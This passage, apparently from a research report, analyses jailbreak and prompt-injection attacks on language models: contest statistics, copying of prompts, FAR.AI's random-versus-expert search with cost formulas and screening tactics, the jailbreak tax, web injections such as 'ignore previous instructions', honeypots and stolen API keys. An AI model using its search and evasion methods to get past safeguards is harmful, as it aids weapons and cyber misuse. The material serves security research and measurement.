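The power-law test doesn't establish an upper limit on complexity either. The researchers compared the power law with the exponential and lognormal distributions, neither of which has an upper limit. A poor fit to a power law suggests that extremely complex prompts are rare, but people may still be able to write them. Text complexity is also only one meaning of sophistication, and it is a poor measure of effort.

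A simpler explanation is that plain prompts worked. By Creo and colleagues' labels, 33% of the jailbreak attempts succeeded. At that rate, each success costs about three cents in the earlier break-even example, where an attempt costs one cent. A crafted attack that costs $5,000 to develop would need nearly half a million successes to pay for itself. The 33% figure depends on the same doubtful labels, but even a much lower rate would give most users no reason to craft anything, so people who could write far more sophisticated prompts would have used plain ones too.

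The shared prompts in *Do Anything Now* suggest that people write more elaborate prompts when models get harder to jailbreak. Its 1,405 jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), about 1.5 times as many as ordinary prompts on the same platforms. They grew longer during 2023, with peaks in the three months when OpenAI released more capable versions of ChatGPT with stronger security. This is only a correlation, but it fits better with attackers keeping prompts simple to save effort than with a fixed limit on how sophisticated their prompts can be.

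Skilled attackers may also be missing from the data. Someone with a reliable method for causing serious harm has good reason not to use it where researchers might publish the conversation. *Do Anything Now* reports that some Discord users tried to keep their prompts secret, and that one family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

### Inventors and copiers

People who copy a jailbreak don't have to repeat the work of developing it, but a log of attempts mixes them with the people who did that work. If one person spends a month on a prompt and 10,000 others paste it, the log contains 10,000 elaborate attempts, but only one month of work went into developing the prompt.

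Few people seem to keep inventing jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts in *Do Anything Now*, 632 did so only once. Only 28 accounts kept refining prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. If those prompts were all different, 3.5% of the accounts produced about 18% of the collection. The most prolific account refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days, and moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to newer models. Some people who posted only once may have invented their prompt, though, so these counts don't separate inventors from copiers exactly.

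Most of the shared prompts also didn't spread far. The researchers grouped prompts with similar wording and found 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted an average of 42 days and involved an average of two accounts. The 11 larger families lasted an average of 208 days and involved an average of 24 accounts.

Voting made it easier for people to find working jailbreak prompts to copy. *JailbreaksOverTime* describes a website, JailbreakChat, where users uploaded prompts and voted for those that succeeded. The site listed the most popular prompts first.

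*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three of the site's most popular prompts on 160 forbidden questions. The best of them worked 99% of the time on GPT-3.5 and every time on DeepSeek-V3, but never on Meta's Llama 3, which answered 39% of the same questions when asked without a jailbreak. The researchers think models like Llama 3 may have learned to recognize and reject such prompts.

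People who copy jailbreak prompts can get around this kind of recognition by rewording them slightly, much as malware sellers repackage old programs. *Do Anything Now* tested its most effective prompts on the November 2023 version of ChatGPT. They worked 48% of the time in their original wording and 86% after the researchers changed 10% of the words.

Other users improvise. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) examined 16,854 prompts from LMSYS and WildChat, the two collections that supplied most of Creo and colleagues' data. GPT-4 identified the tactics in each prompt, and the researchers merged those with similar definitions. They found 105,438 uses of 5,688 distinct tactics, or about six tactics per prompt. The 20 most common tactics made up only a small fraction of the total.

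Many of the tactics, such as asking politely or telling the model what format to use, are ordinary writing choices that take no special skill. The number of tactics also depends on how similar two definitions had to be before the researchers merged them. It is more likely that people combined familiar tactics in many ways than that they invented thousands of new ones. This would produce varied prompts without making them complex. Software can combine tactics too. When the researchers had a language model do so, it jailbroke GPT-4 on 80% of a set of harmful requests, with an average of about nine queries.

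### Watching players copy attacks

Logs rarely show where someone got a prompt, but *Tensor Trust* (2023) introduced an online game that recorded it. Each player protects a virtual bank account with instructions to a language model and writes prompts to get other players' models to grant access. Players can read every attack on their own account, including those that worked.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, found that within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their own defense, but only 0.7% of those that had failed. Players used 0.03% of a baseline set of attacks that were circulating among similar players at the same time but that they hadn't received.

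Players quickly copied attacks that worked. Of the successful attacks that they reused within two weeks, they reused 81% within the first day. They also judged attacks by whether they fully succeeded. Sometimes the model's reply began with "access granted" but then continued, which the game didn't count as a success. Players reused these near-misses about as rarely as other failed attacks.

In 23.2% of successful hijacks (attacks that got the model to grant access directly), the attacker had received the same text from someone else before first using it. Copying therefore contributed substantially to the successes, though in most of them the attacker had written, adapted or found the text in some other way. Most copiers were already attacking other players, so seeing a working attack seems to have given active attackers another text to use without drawing in many new attackers.

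Victims used the same information to improve their defenses. When they returned to the game within a week of a breach, they changed their defense 78% of the time. The success rate of similar attacks against them then fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other players. A copied attack is therefore most useful when used quickly against people who haven't seen it.

### Success in public contests

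Three contests with cash prizes provide even more attempts. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues ran HackAPrompt, in which people tried to make models ignore their instructions and produce a set phrase or reveal a secret, and analyzed it in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023). For *LLMail-Inject* (2025), Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues asked people to write emails that would trick an AI assistant into sending an unauthorized message. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest run by Gray Swan, in which an attack had to make an AI agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, hide this from the user.

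| Contest or game | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, practice area | Over 2,800 | 560,161 | 43,295 (7.7%) | 13 |
| Tensor Trust | 3,244 | 415,644 | About 32,800 (7.9%) | 13 |
| LLMail-Inject, first phase | 621 | 370,724 | About 3,000 (0.8%) | About 120 |
| Gray Swan | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 (3.2%) | 31 |

The success rates are weak evidence of which models were safest, because the tasks and defenses differed. They also depend on what counts as an attempt. HackAPrompt contestants succeeded 7.7% of the time in the practice area but 83.2% of the time in their official entries, because they experimented first and then entered what had worked. The official entries alone therefore understate how often attackers fail.

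In the Gray Swan contest, the 50 most active people made about 88% of the attempts, and the 50 most successful people had about 88% of the successes. If these were largely the same people, they averaged about 4,800 attempts and 152 successes each, while everyone else averaged 79 attempts and 2.5 successes. Both groups would then have succeeded about 3% of the time, and the top contestants would have had more successes because they tried far more often. They may still have been more skilled than the others if they spent more of their attempts on harder targets.

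Invention was also concentrated among a few people. Dziemian and colleagues found five attack templates that worked in at least three scenarios with only small changes. For four of the five, a single person had contributed every successful version. The most widely useful one worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and its inventor reused it dozens of times.

An attack developed on a strong model is also more useful to people who copy attacks, because it is more likely to work on other models. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the contest, and tried them on the others. Between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a more vulnerable model, succeeded on Opus 4.5.

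### How free attempts and prizes favor volume

Contestants could fail as often as they liked without paying a fee or losing an account, so even a very low chance of success could make another try worthwhile. Prizes also give people a reason to continue long after they would otherwise have lost interest. The Gray Swan contest offered $40,000, or about 15 cents per attempt, while the spam campaign described earlier earned $0.000008 per email.

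Feedback makes another try even more valuable. Abdelnabi and colleagues told contestants which stages of each attack had succeeded. Teams that eventually beat a defense first failed 89 times on average against a classifier that screened the text, and 506 times against a language model that judged each email. The standard deviations were much larger than the averages, so a few very persistent teams probably raised the averages. A real attacker who tried this on one company would have to send an employee hundreds of suspicious emails, usually without learning why they had failed.

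A contest's scoring and prizes can also encourage attackers to refine their prompts and influence which models they attack. HackAPrompt gave higher scores for shorter prompts, so contestants kept refining prompts that already worked. It also doubled the score for attacks on ChatGPT and offered a separate prize for attacks on the open model FlanT5-XXL. About 90% of the attempts in the practice area went to those two models, although a third model was the default. Schulhoff and colleagues attribute this to the bonus and the prize.

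In the second phase of LLMail-Inject, the organizers removed the reward for copying by blocking the attacks from the first phase, along with close paraphrases. They then collected 3,688 new attacks that got the assistant to send a message, including some that a defense had detected. The original text classifier detected 43% of these, compared with 60% of the equivalent attacks from the first phase. This suggests that people can write subtler attacks when copying stops working, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling. But nobody in the second phase beat GPT-4o-mini when it had all the defenses at once, and the organizers had strengthened several of those defenses between the phases.

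### Evidence from newer models

The conversation logs are too old to show how ordinary users behave with 2026 models. WildChat, the only collection that Creo and colleagues could track over time, covers conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Contests and replayed attacks provide some newer evidence.

In the Gray Swan contest, which tested models from 2025, the number of successes against every model still grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. But the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, against which contestants never succeeded in 24 of the 37 main scenarios. The organizers had asked providers to turn off extra filters, so the deployed products were probably harder to attack.

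Old attacks tend to work less often on newer models. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their contest on models that hadn't been part of it. The attacks worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o and 23% on GPT-5. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on techniques from the contest. Ninety worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on GPT-5.2. One success in 50 is a low rate, but a program can write and send such attacks very cheaply. The researchers didn't try to improve the attacks that failed, so a persistent attacker might do better.

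In a contest in March and April 2026, participants put their effort into building software rather than making individual attempts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports that they submitted 21 automated attackers and 20 automated defenders, all using a small open model called gpt-oss-20b. Once someone has built such an attacker, running it again takes little effort. In tests with a basic attacker and defender, the attack worked more than 70% of the time in seven of the 21 scenarios and never worked in three. The same unevenness made repeated attempts wasteful on the hardest requests. The contest provides little evidence about the leading models of 2026, though, because gpt-oss-20b is much weaker than they are.

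Conversation logs from 2026 could help settle whether attackers' skill has a ceiling. Simple prompts probably succeed much less often on current models than they did in 2023. If people are stuck at one level of complexity, their prompts should look much the same as before, and more people should be giving up. If they wrote simple prompts only to avoid unnecessary work, those who still want forbidden answers should now be copying more from the few people who invent methods that work, or putting more effort into their own.

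## Random search compared with expert attack on 2026 models

Contest records can't cleanly separate skill from persistence because the people who succeed most also tend to try most. A better test would have skilled and unskilled attackers use the same techniques on the same models. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, came close to this in July 2026 with the study behind its AI Security Leaderboard. Timm and colleagues selected one set of attacks at random, had an experienced attacker select another, and tried both on four companies' flagship models.

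### One toolbox, two ways of choosing

The toolbox held 67 techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three were core techniques that carry the harmful request, and the other 44 were optional additions that change the request's setting or form, or follow it up. The techniques fit together in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) chose another 500. Both sets covered the core techniques about evenly, so the expert couldn't build all 500 combinations around one favorite.

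The random attacks mostly used parts that other people had already invented, so they weren't crude in every sense. The study compares choosing those parts at random with choosing them well.

The researchers used the attacks to try to extract answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Trying every combination on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so they screened the combinations in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least four in a domain, they tried it on 24 new requests from that domain. If it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. They counted a combination that worked on at least 75% of the 72 as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

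Automated graders decided whether an answer was compliant, on topic and detailed enough. In a check against human judgments of 600 answers, they passed 2.3% of the failures and rejected 23.6% of the successes. If the wrong rejections were spread evenly across successes, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 76%. The 75% threshold was therefore stricter than it sounds, and the counts below are probably too low.

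### Skill helped only where chance already worked

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The table counts a combination once if it was universal in at least one domain. Timm and colleagues describe the expert as finding roughly ten times as many jailbreaks as random search, from a set of combinations half the size. Per combination, the expert found 12 times as many universal jailbreaks as random search on Grok and 26 times as many on Gemini. Random search needed about 16 combinations for each universal jailbreak on Grok and 56 on Gemini, while the expert needed one or two.

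None of the expert's choices or the random ones succeeded on Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Zero successes in 1,000 random combinations is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, 300,000 combinations would work in a space of 100 million.

The weak models resisted jailbreaks better in biology. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four, and the expert found none for Grok 4.5 after finding ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. One likely reason is that all four companies block most biology requests before they reach the model. When the researchers sent requests without a jailbreak, Grok's outer filter stopped more than 80% of those about biology, but fewer than 10% of those about explosives, cyberattacks, or radiological and nuclear threats.

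Timm and colleagues also ranked the ten model-domain pairs for Grok and Gemini by how often the random attacks succeeded and by how often the expert's did. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Moving each of the ten pairs by one place would give about the same correlation. So the expert mostly got more out of the weak points that random search had already exposed. The expert did this largely by leaving out techniques that did nothing or lowered the success rate, which random combinations often included, and by reusing a few that helped.

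The study's design probably raised this correlation. Both sets drew on the same 67 techniques, and one person chose all 500 expert combinations. An expert free to invent techniques might have found weak points that no combination of existing techniques could reach.

### Asking the same question ten times

To test the effect of repetition alone, the researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times with no jailbreak. They counted a request as answered if any of the ten tries produced a harmful answer. Grok answered 15 requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none. All 17 were technical questions with no stated harmful purpose.

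The success curves described earlier suggest that hundreds of tries would do better than ten. But Fable 5's outer filter stopped all of these requests before they reached the model, so repeating the same text more times might have achieved nothing there. The variety of the attempts mattered much more than their number. On Grok, 3,600 plain requests produced answers to 4% of the questions, while about one random combination in 16 could unlock at least three quarters of a domain.

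### Where the dollar figures come from

The prices given earlier for finding a universal jailbreak, $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini, are the cost of the random search on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies totals of roughly $3,650 and $5,000. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), adds a figure of $24 for cyberattacks on Grok alone and says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked across every domain. The technical report doesn't support the second claim, because a jailbreak had to be universal in only one domain to count and random search found none for biology.

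Many attackers need only one universal jailbreak and would stop when they had it. For them, Timm and colleagues made a separate estimate for each domain, which multiplies four factors:

cost = c × t × n × r

Here c is the average price of one attempt, which depends on the length of the texts and the company's prices, and t is the average number of tests per candidate combination. To be confident that a jailbreak is reliable, an attacker needs about 103 tests. With that many, a jailbreak that works 85% of the time has an 80% chance of passing, while one that works 75% of the time has at most a 5% chance. An attacker can save money by first testing each candidate on eight requests and dropping it if it works on fewer than four, so that most candidates never get the full test.

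The third factor, n, is the number of candidates the attacker goes through for each confirmed success. The last, r, corrects for near-duplicates. If ten working jailbreaks share no parts, r is 1, and if they are all variations on the same idea, r approaches 10. This correction is open to question, because someone drawing at random from a pool is as likely to hit one of ten similar jailbreaks as one of ten different ones. It makes more sense for measuring how many separate vulnerabilities a company has to fix.

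Suppose an attempt costs two cents, one candidate in ten passes the screen, the attacker goes through 100 candidates per success, and r is 2. The average candidate then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 tests, and the jailbreak costs $70. Without the screen, every candidate takes 103 tests and the cost rises to $412. The study's own estimates show a similar gap:

| Domain | Grok 4.5, screening first | Grok 4.5, no screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, screening first | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screening |
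|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

Dropping bad candidates early makes the search 5 to 11 times cheaper. One test per candidate is enough for this screening, and it brings the median cost across domains to $129 on Grok and $323 on Gemini, compared with $164 and $393 for eight tests.

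The two methods identify different domains as Grok's weakest. Breaking Grok in cyber costs only $24 by the simple average, but cyber is the most expensive of the four breakable domains for an attacker who stops at the first success. Near-duplicates may be part of the reason, since they lower the average but also raise r. The ranking of the models is more reliable because it stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

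The entry ">$14,200" (">$14.2k" in the study) marks cases where the search found no universal jailbreak, which include every domain on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. With no successes, n would be infinite, so the researchers priced the search as if the pool had held three successes. This follows a standard statistical rule that if something never happens in a long series of trials, we can be 95% confident that the expected number of occurrences was no more than about three. The entry means that if a universal jailbreak of this kind exists, an attacker using this method would probably have to spend at least $14,200 to find it, and possibly far more. Because the figure is the same in every such case, it doesn't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

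### What the prices leave out

According to the launch post, a person could find the components of some of the successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of web searching. But FAR.AI also had to write software to combine the components, run them and grade the answers, and the $58 does not include that work.

The price also leaves out the expert's time. For someone who needs one universal jailbreak for one domain, hiring an expert can save at most the cost of the random search, about $100 to $200 on Grok and $300 to $600 on Gemini. At $100 an hour, an expert would save money only if the work took less than an hour or two on Grok, or three to six hours on Gemini. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that experts at AISI took from ten minutes to seven hours, depending on the model and the topic. Those were different models, but the range suggests that neither method is always cheaper.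 An expert is a better investment for someone who needs a steady supply of jailbreaks to replace those that the provider blocks.

The test also left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker tries something, observes the result and adjusts. Timm and colleagues considered these too expensive to run at this scale, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said explicitly that the test was not the hardest possible. This omission matters most for the two models that withstood the test. AISI broke an earlier version of Anthropic's safeguards with an adaptive attack that cost about $330, far less than $14,200. However, the attack took 660,000 queries, and a real attacker would have to send them without losing too many accounts.

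Other people have broken both of the models that FAR.AI couldn't. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Fable 5 had a cybersecurity bypass that led to the export controls, but Anthropic had dealt with it before FAR.AI tested the model in mid-July. The government lifted its restrictions on June 30, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Fable 5 might have done worse in a test a month earlier, though the bypass was narrow and may not have met the 75% bar.

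Newer models have appeared since July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, this was 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological weapons on GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These per-attempt rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks, but they show that some attacks still succeed. In Gray Swan's contest that month, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which worked. About three quarters of the participants never succeeded.

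### Learning which known method works

FAR.AI's random search did not use its failures to choose what to try next. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person with no expertise could do better with a simple program that tracks which jailbreaks work. The program chose from 70 known jailbreaks to attack 15 models that anyone can download. It tried one jailbreak on each of about 9,000 practice requests, gradually favoring the jailbreaks that succeeded, and then moved on to 1,239 new requests. Trying all 70 on every practice request would have taken more than 630,000 attempts.

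The best version of the program succeeded about 37 percentage points more often than picking jailbreaks at random. With five tries at each new request, average success reached 97%. The program was most useful where a jailbreak that usually worked well failed. On gpt-oss-20b, one of the best jailbreaks overall worked on only 6% of requests, while the program reached 49%. When the researchers removed the 60 best jailbreaks and left the ten worst, several versions of the program still succeeded about half the time, compared with about 20% for random choice.

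A beginner can replace some of the expert's judgment with a few thousand attempts, at least on easy targets. These models were very easy, since they answered 44% of the harmful requests with no jailbreak. In a small trial on Grok, the program used preferences it had learned on a small Llama model and succeeded 21% of the time, though the rate varied with the settings and the time of day. Practicing on Grok itself might have worked better, but it would have meant sending thousands of harmful requests to a company that can ban the sender. Without any practice, the programs that tried one jailbreak at a time did much worse.

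Attackers need little skill to defeat the weakest safeguards. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and low-skill attackers succeeded at least 98% of the time in every domain.

### What a jailbroken answer is worth

Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant but not that they were accurate, which matters because even a cheap jailbreak is of little use if the answers are wrong.

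Accuracy is hard to check for a weapon design, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, jailbroke them, and marked the results. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of accuracy that the model loses:

tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Refusals don't count toward jailbroken accuracy, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers that the attacker gets. It ranged from almost nothing to 92%, depending on the jailbreak. At 92%, an attacker needs 12.5 times as many answers to get the same number of correct ones, and may be unable to tell which are correct. A jailbreak's success rate was a poor predictor of its tax, and the tax was about the same for the largest Llama model as for the smaller ones.

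*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion about stronger models. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of biology and science questions. The average jailbreak tax, the share of accuracy lost, was 33.1% on Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% on Opus 4.6 when it reasoned for as long as it could. An attacker would therefore need about 1.5 times as many answers as usual to get a correct one from a jailbroken Haiku, and 1.08 times as many from Opus.

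The two studies used different jailbreaks, which may explain part of the disagreement. The highest taxes in 2025 came from methods in which another AI model rewrites the request, which can damage the question. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and reported the best of ten ways of asking the question for each jailbreak. But the tax was also lower for stronger models within their study, which used the same set of jailbreaks throughout. One reason is that many of the jailbreaks encode the request, and Opus can decode it more reliably than Haiku.

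Zhu and colleagues' results also show why it helps to separate complexity from effort. The more text a jailbreak added to the request, the more accuracy the model tended to lose (a rank correlation of 0.69). But an attack produced by a long automated search got past Anthropic's classifiers at least 92% of the time and lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Some of the elaborate codes also got past the classifiers more than half the time, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. An attacker without the resources for the search may therefore get worse answers by using a complicated jailbreak instead.

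Timm and colleagues cite this research as evidence that the tax disappears as models improve, a stronger claim than the data support. Zhu and colleagues studied only one company's models and used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. The tax was also larger on tasks that take more reasoning. In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 as an agent, the average loss was 40%.

Small losses in accuracy can compound over a long task. If a project has ten steps that must all be right, and a jailbreak lowers the chance of getting each one right by 7.7%, the chance of finishing the project falls by 55%. With Haiku's 33.1% loss per step, it falls by 98%. A $58 jailbreak could therefore be well worth buying to get one fact, yet nearly useless for a task that needs ten correct answers in a row.

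## Mass probing of deployed AI systems outside the laboratory

Contestants and researchers attack AI models by invitation. Evidence of uninvited attacks comes from people who search the web for hidden instructions, run decoy servers or investigate accounts that broke an AI company's rules.

### Hidden instructions on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) measured how common prompt injection is on ordinary websites. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". They then checked the matches to exclude articles that only discussed the subject. Among 1.2 billion pages, they found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They found more through two search engines for internet-connected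 machines, for a total of 15,387.

Most of the injections were copies or near-copies. The researchers grouped them into 363 templates, 54 of which covered 95% of the injections. The most common template, with 3,504 injections, was an instruction for the AI to return random numbers. The number of pages is a poor measure of how many people place injections, because one template, a request for a story, appeared on 1,463 pages that belonged to just two sites. Site operators wrote 81% of the injections in Common Crawl, while 1.8% were in comments and other posts by users.

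Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by apparent purpose. Some fit more than one category, so the counts add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI | 8,894 | Output random or endless text |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | Don't train on this page |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a certain word if you are an AI |
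| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | Treat this page as the authority |
| Stealing data | 13 | Reveal hidden instructions or secrets |

Many of the people who wrote the injections seem to be site owners who want to keep out programs that collect their content. Fewer than one in 1,000 injections was an attempt to steal data. Another 157, listed in the table as disruption, contained commands such as deleting a database.

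The injections seldom worked. The researchers asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 differently worded injections, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models that received the page as plain text followed the injected instruction 8% of the time, while closed commercial models did so in only five of 800 runs. Many pages were too long for the model to process, so some of the failures weren't due to resistance. The test covered only summaries, and an assistant that can send emails or make payments might behave differently.

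A yield this low gives a site owner no reason to stop, since leaving a line of text in a page's code takes no money or effort. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

Khodayari and colleagues could find only injections whose wording resembled known attacks, which partly explains why 99% of those they found openly told the AI to abandon its task. They would have missed an attacker who wrote a plausible paragraph without stock phrases, hid the instruction in an image, or showed it only to AI visitors. Their figures are good evidence that thousands of crude injections exist, but do little to establish that well-made ones are rare.

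Google searched the same archive, whose monthly editions hold 2 to 3 billion pages, and had its Gemini model and then human reviewers check the matches. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to improve a site's standing in AI answers, guidance on how to summarize a page, or attempts to keep AI systems away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but these were crude. Google didn't find significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

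Malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the counts behind that percentage, so the increase may be only a few dozen pages. The archive also leaves out most social media. Google says attackers had little reason to develop sophisticated attacks, because prompt injection used to be difficult and even a hijacked assistant often couldn't reliably carry out a harmful action. The company expects the number and quality of attacks to grow as assistants become more capable and attackers automate their work.

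Businesses already have a reason to pay for prompt injection if it brings them customers. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The companies typically put the prompt behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opened the user's own assistant with a request to summarize the page and remember the company as, for example, a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, including a security company. Free software lets a site add such a button about as easily as any other plugin, so setup costs almost nothing and each further click costs the company nothing.

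Microsoft counted distinct prompts, so its figures don't show how many people clicked. It reports that the prompts' success varied between assistants and over time, but doesn't give a success rate. It couldn't reproduce several of the behaviors previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

### Open servers and stolen keys

Some people search for AI models that others have left unprotected. Many organizations and hobbyists run models on their own servers with programs such as Ollama, often without requiring a password. Anyone who finds such a server can use the model at the owner's expense. Security companies study these searches with honeypots, which are decoy servers that record everyone who connects.

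GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its Ollama honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. One campaign sent about 80,000 requests to find out which models were available, according to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026). HackingPassion reports that this took 11 days, or about one request every 12 seconds. A second campaign tried to make the servers connect to machines the attackers controlled, and peaked over Christmas with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours.

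From February to June 2026, Zenity Labs recorded tens of thousands of similar probes from hundreds of internet addresses. The probes only checked whether a server was running, which models it offered and what else it could do, and none exploited a flaw. They aren't attempts as defined earlier, because they don't try to get past a safeguard. But they help attackers avoid the difficulty Herley's targeted attackers have in recognizing valuable targets, because an open model server returns these details to anyone who queries it.

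Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught three visitors to its decoys using them as free computing power for hacking tools. Two ran autonomous programs that search for security holes. The third ran a coding assistant with a persona written to keep it from refusing requests.

Security companies are the only source for these counts, and they have an interest in making the threat look large. The counts also depend on how many honeypots a company runs and how it defines a session. Honeypots can't show how many real servers the same attackers took over.

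Attackers can also steal access to AI companies' own models. Software that uses one of these models sends an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer to bill. Developers sometimes leave these keys in published apps or code. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and had software search them for keys and other secrets. Most apps yield nothing in a volume attack like this, but the criminal needed only ten rented computers to run it.

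Someone with a stolen key pays nothing for another attempt, because the provider bills the key's owner. In the earlier break-even example, at one cent per attempt, a crafted attack had to produce 501 successes to be cheaper than crude attempts. HackingPassion describes a marketplace that sells stolen access for 40 to 60% below normal prices. At half price, the break-even point doubles to about 1,002 successes. If attempts are free, a crafted attack can never recover its development cost by needing fewer attempts, though it may still save time.

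A ban also matters much less to an attacker using a stolen key, since the provider sees the owner's name on the activity and would be cutting off a paying customer. The attacker mainly has to worry about how long the key will last. In two of Anthropic's cases, attackers had access for long enough to do a lot of damage. One group ran attacks for about three weeks on a key it had taken from a victim. A lone activist who targeted European political organizations worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, rotating between them to blend in with their owners' traffic. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

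Another of Anthropic's cases combined prompt injection with key theft. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in the system that an AI vendor used for automated testing, and the system handed over the vendor's keys for several companies' models. The criminal then repeated the method against about thirty AI companies in four days, with small changes for each. The method took skill to find but little effort to reuse. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the thirty attacks succeeded. The criminal's stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt to reach one failed.

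### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors from using their models this way. Anthropic also doesn't offer Claude in China, so a Chinese company that wants Claude's answers has to get them through intermediaries or false accounts.

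Anthropic has published two sets of figures on Chinese companies that it accuses of copying Claude. The first appeared in February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and covered about 24,000 accounts. The second was part of its September threat report.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
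| MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

Copying a model takes many queries because the copy learns a skill from a large number of varied examples, whereas a jailbreaker may need only one good answer. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any office worker might send. The prompt becomes suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it.

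The number of requests per account varied widely. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days from 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day, which is about what an ordinary user might send.

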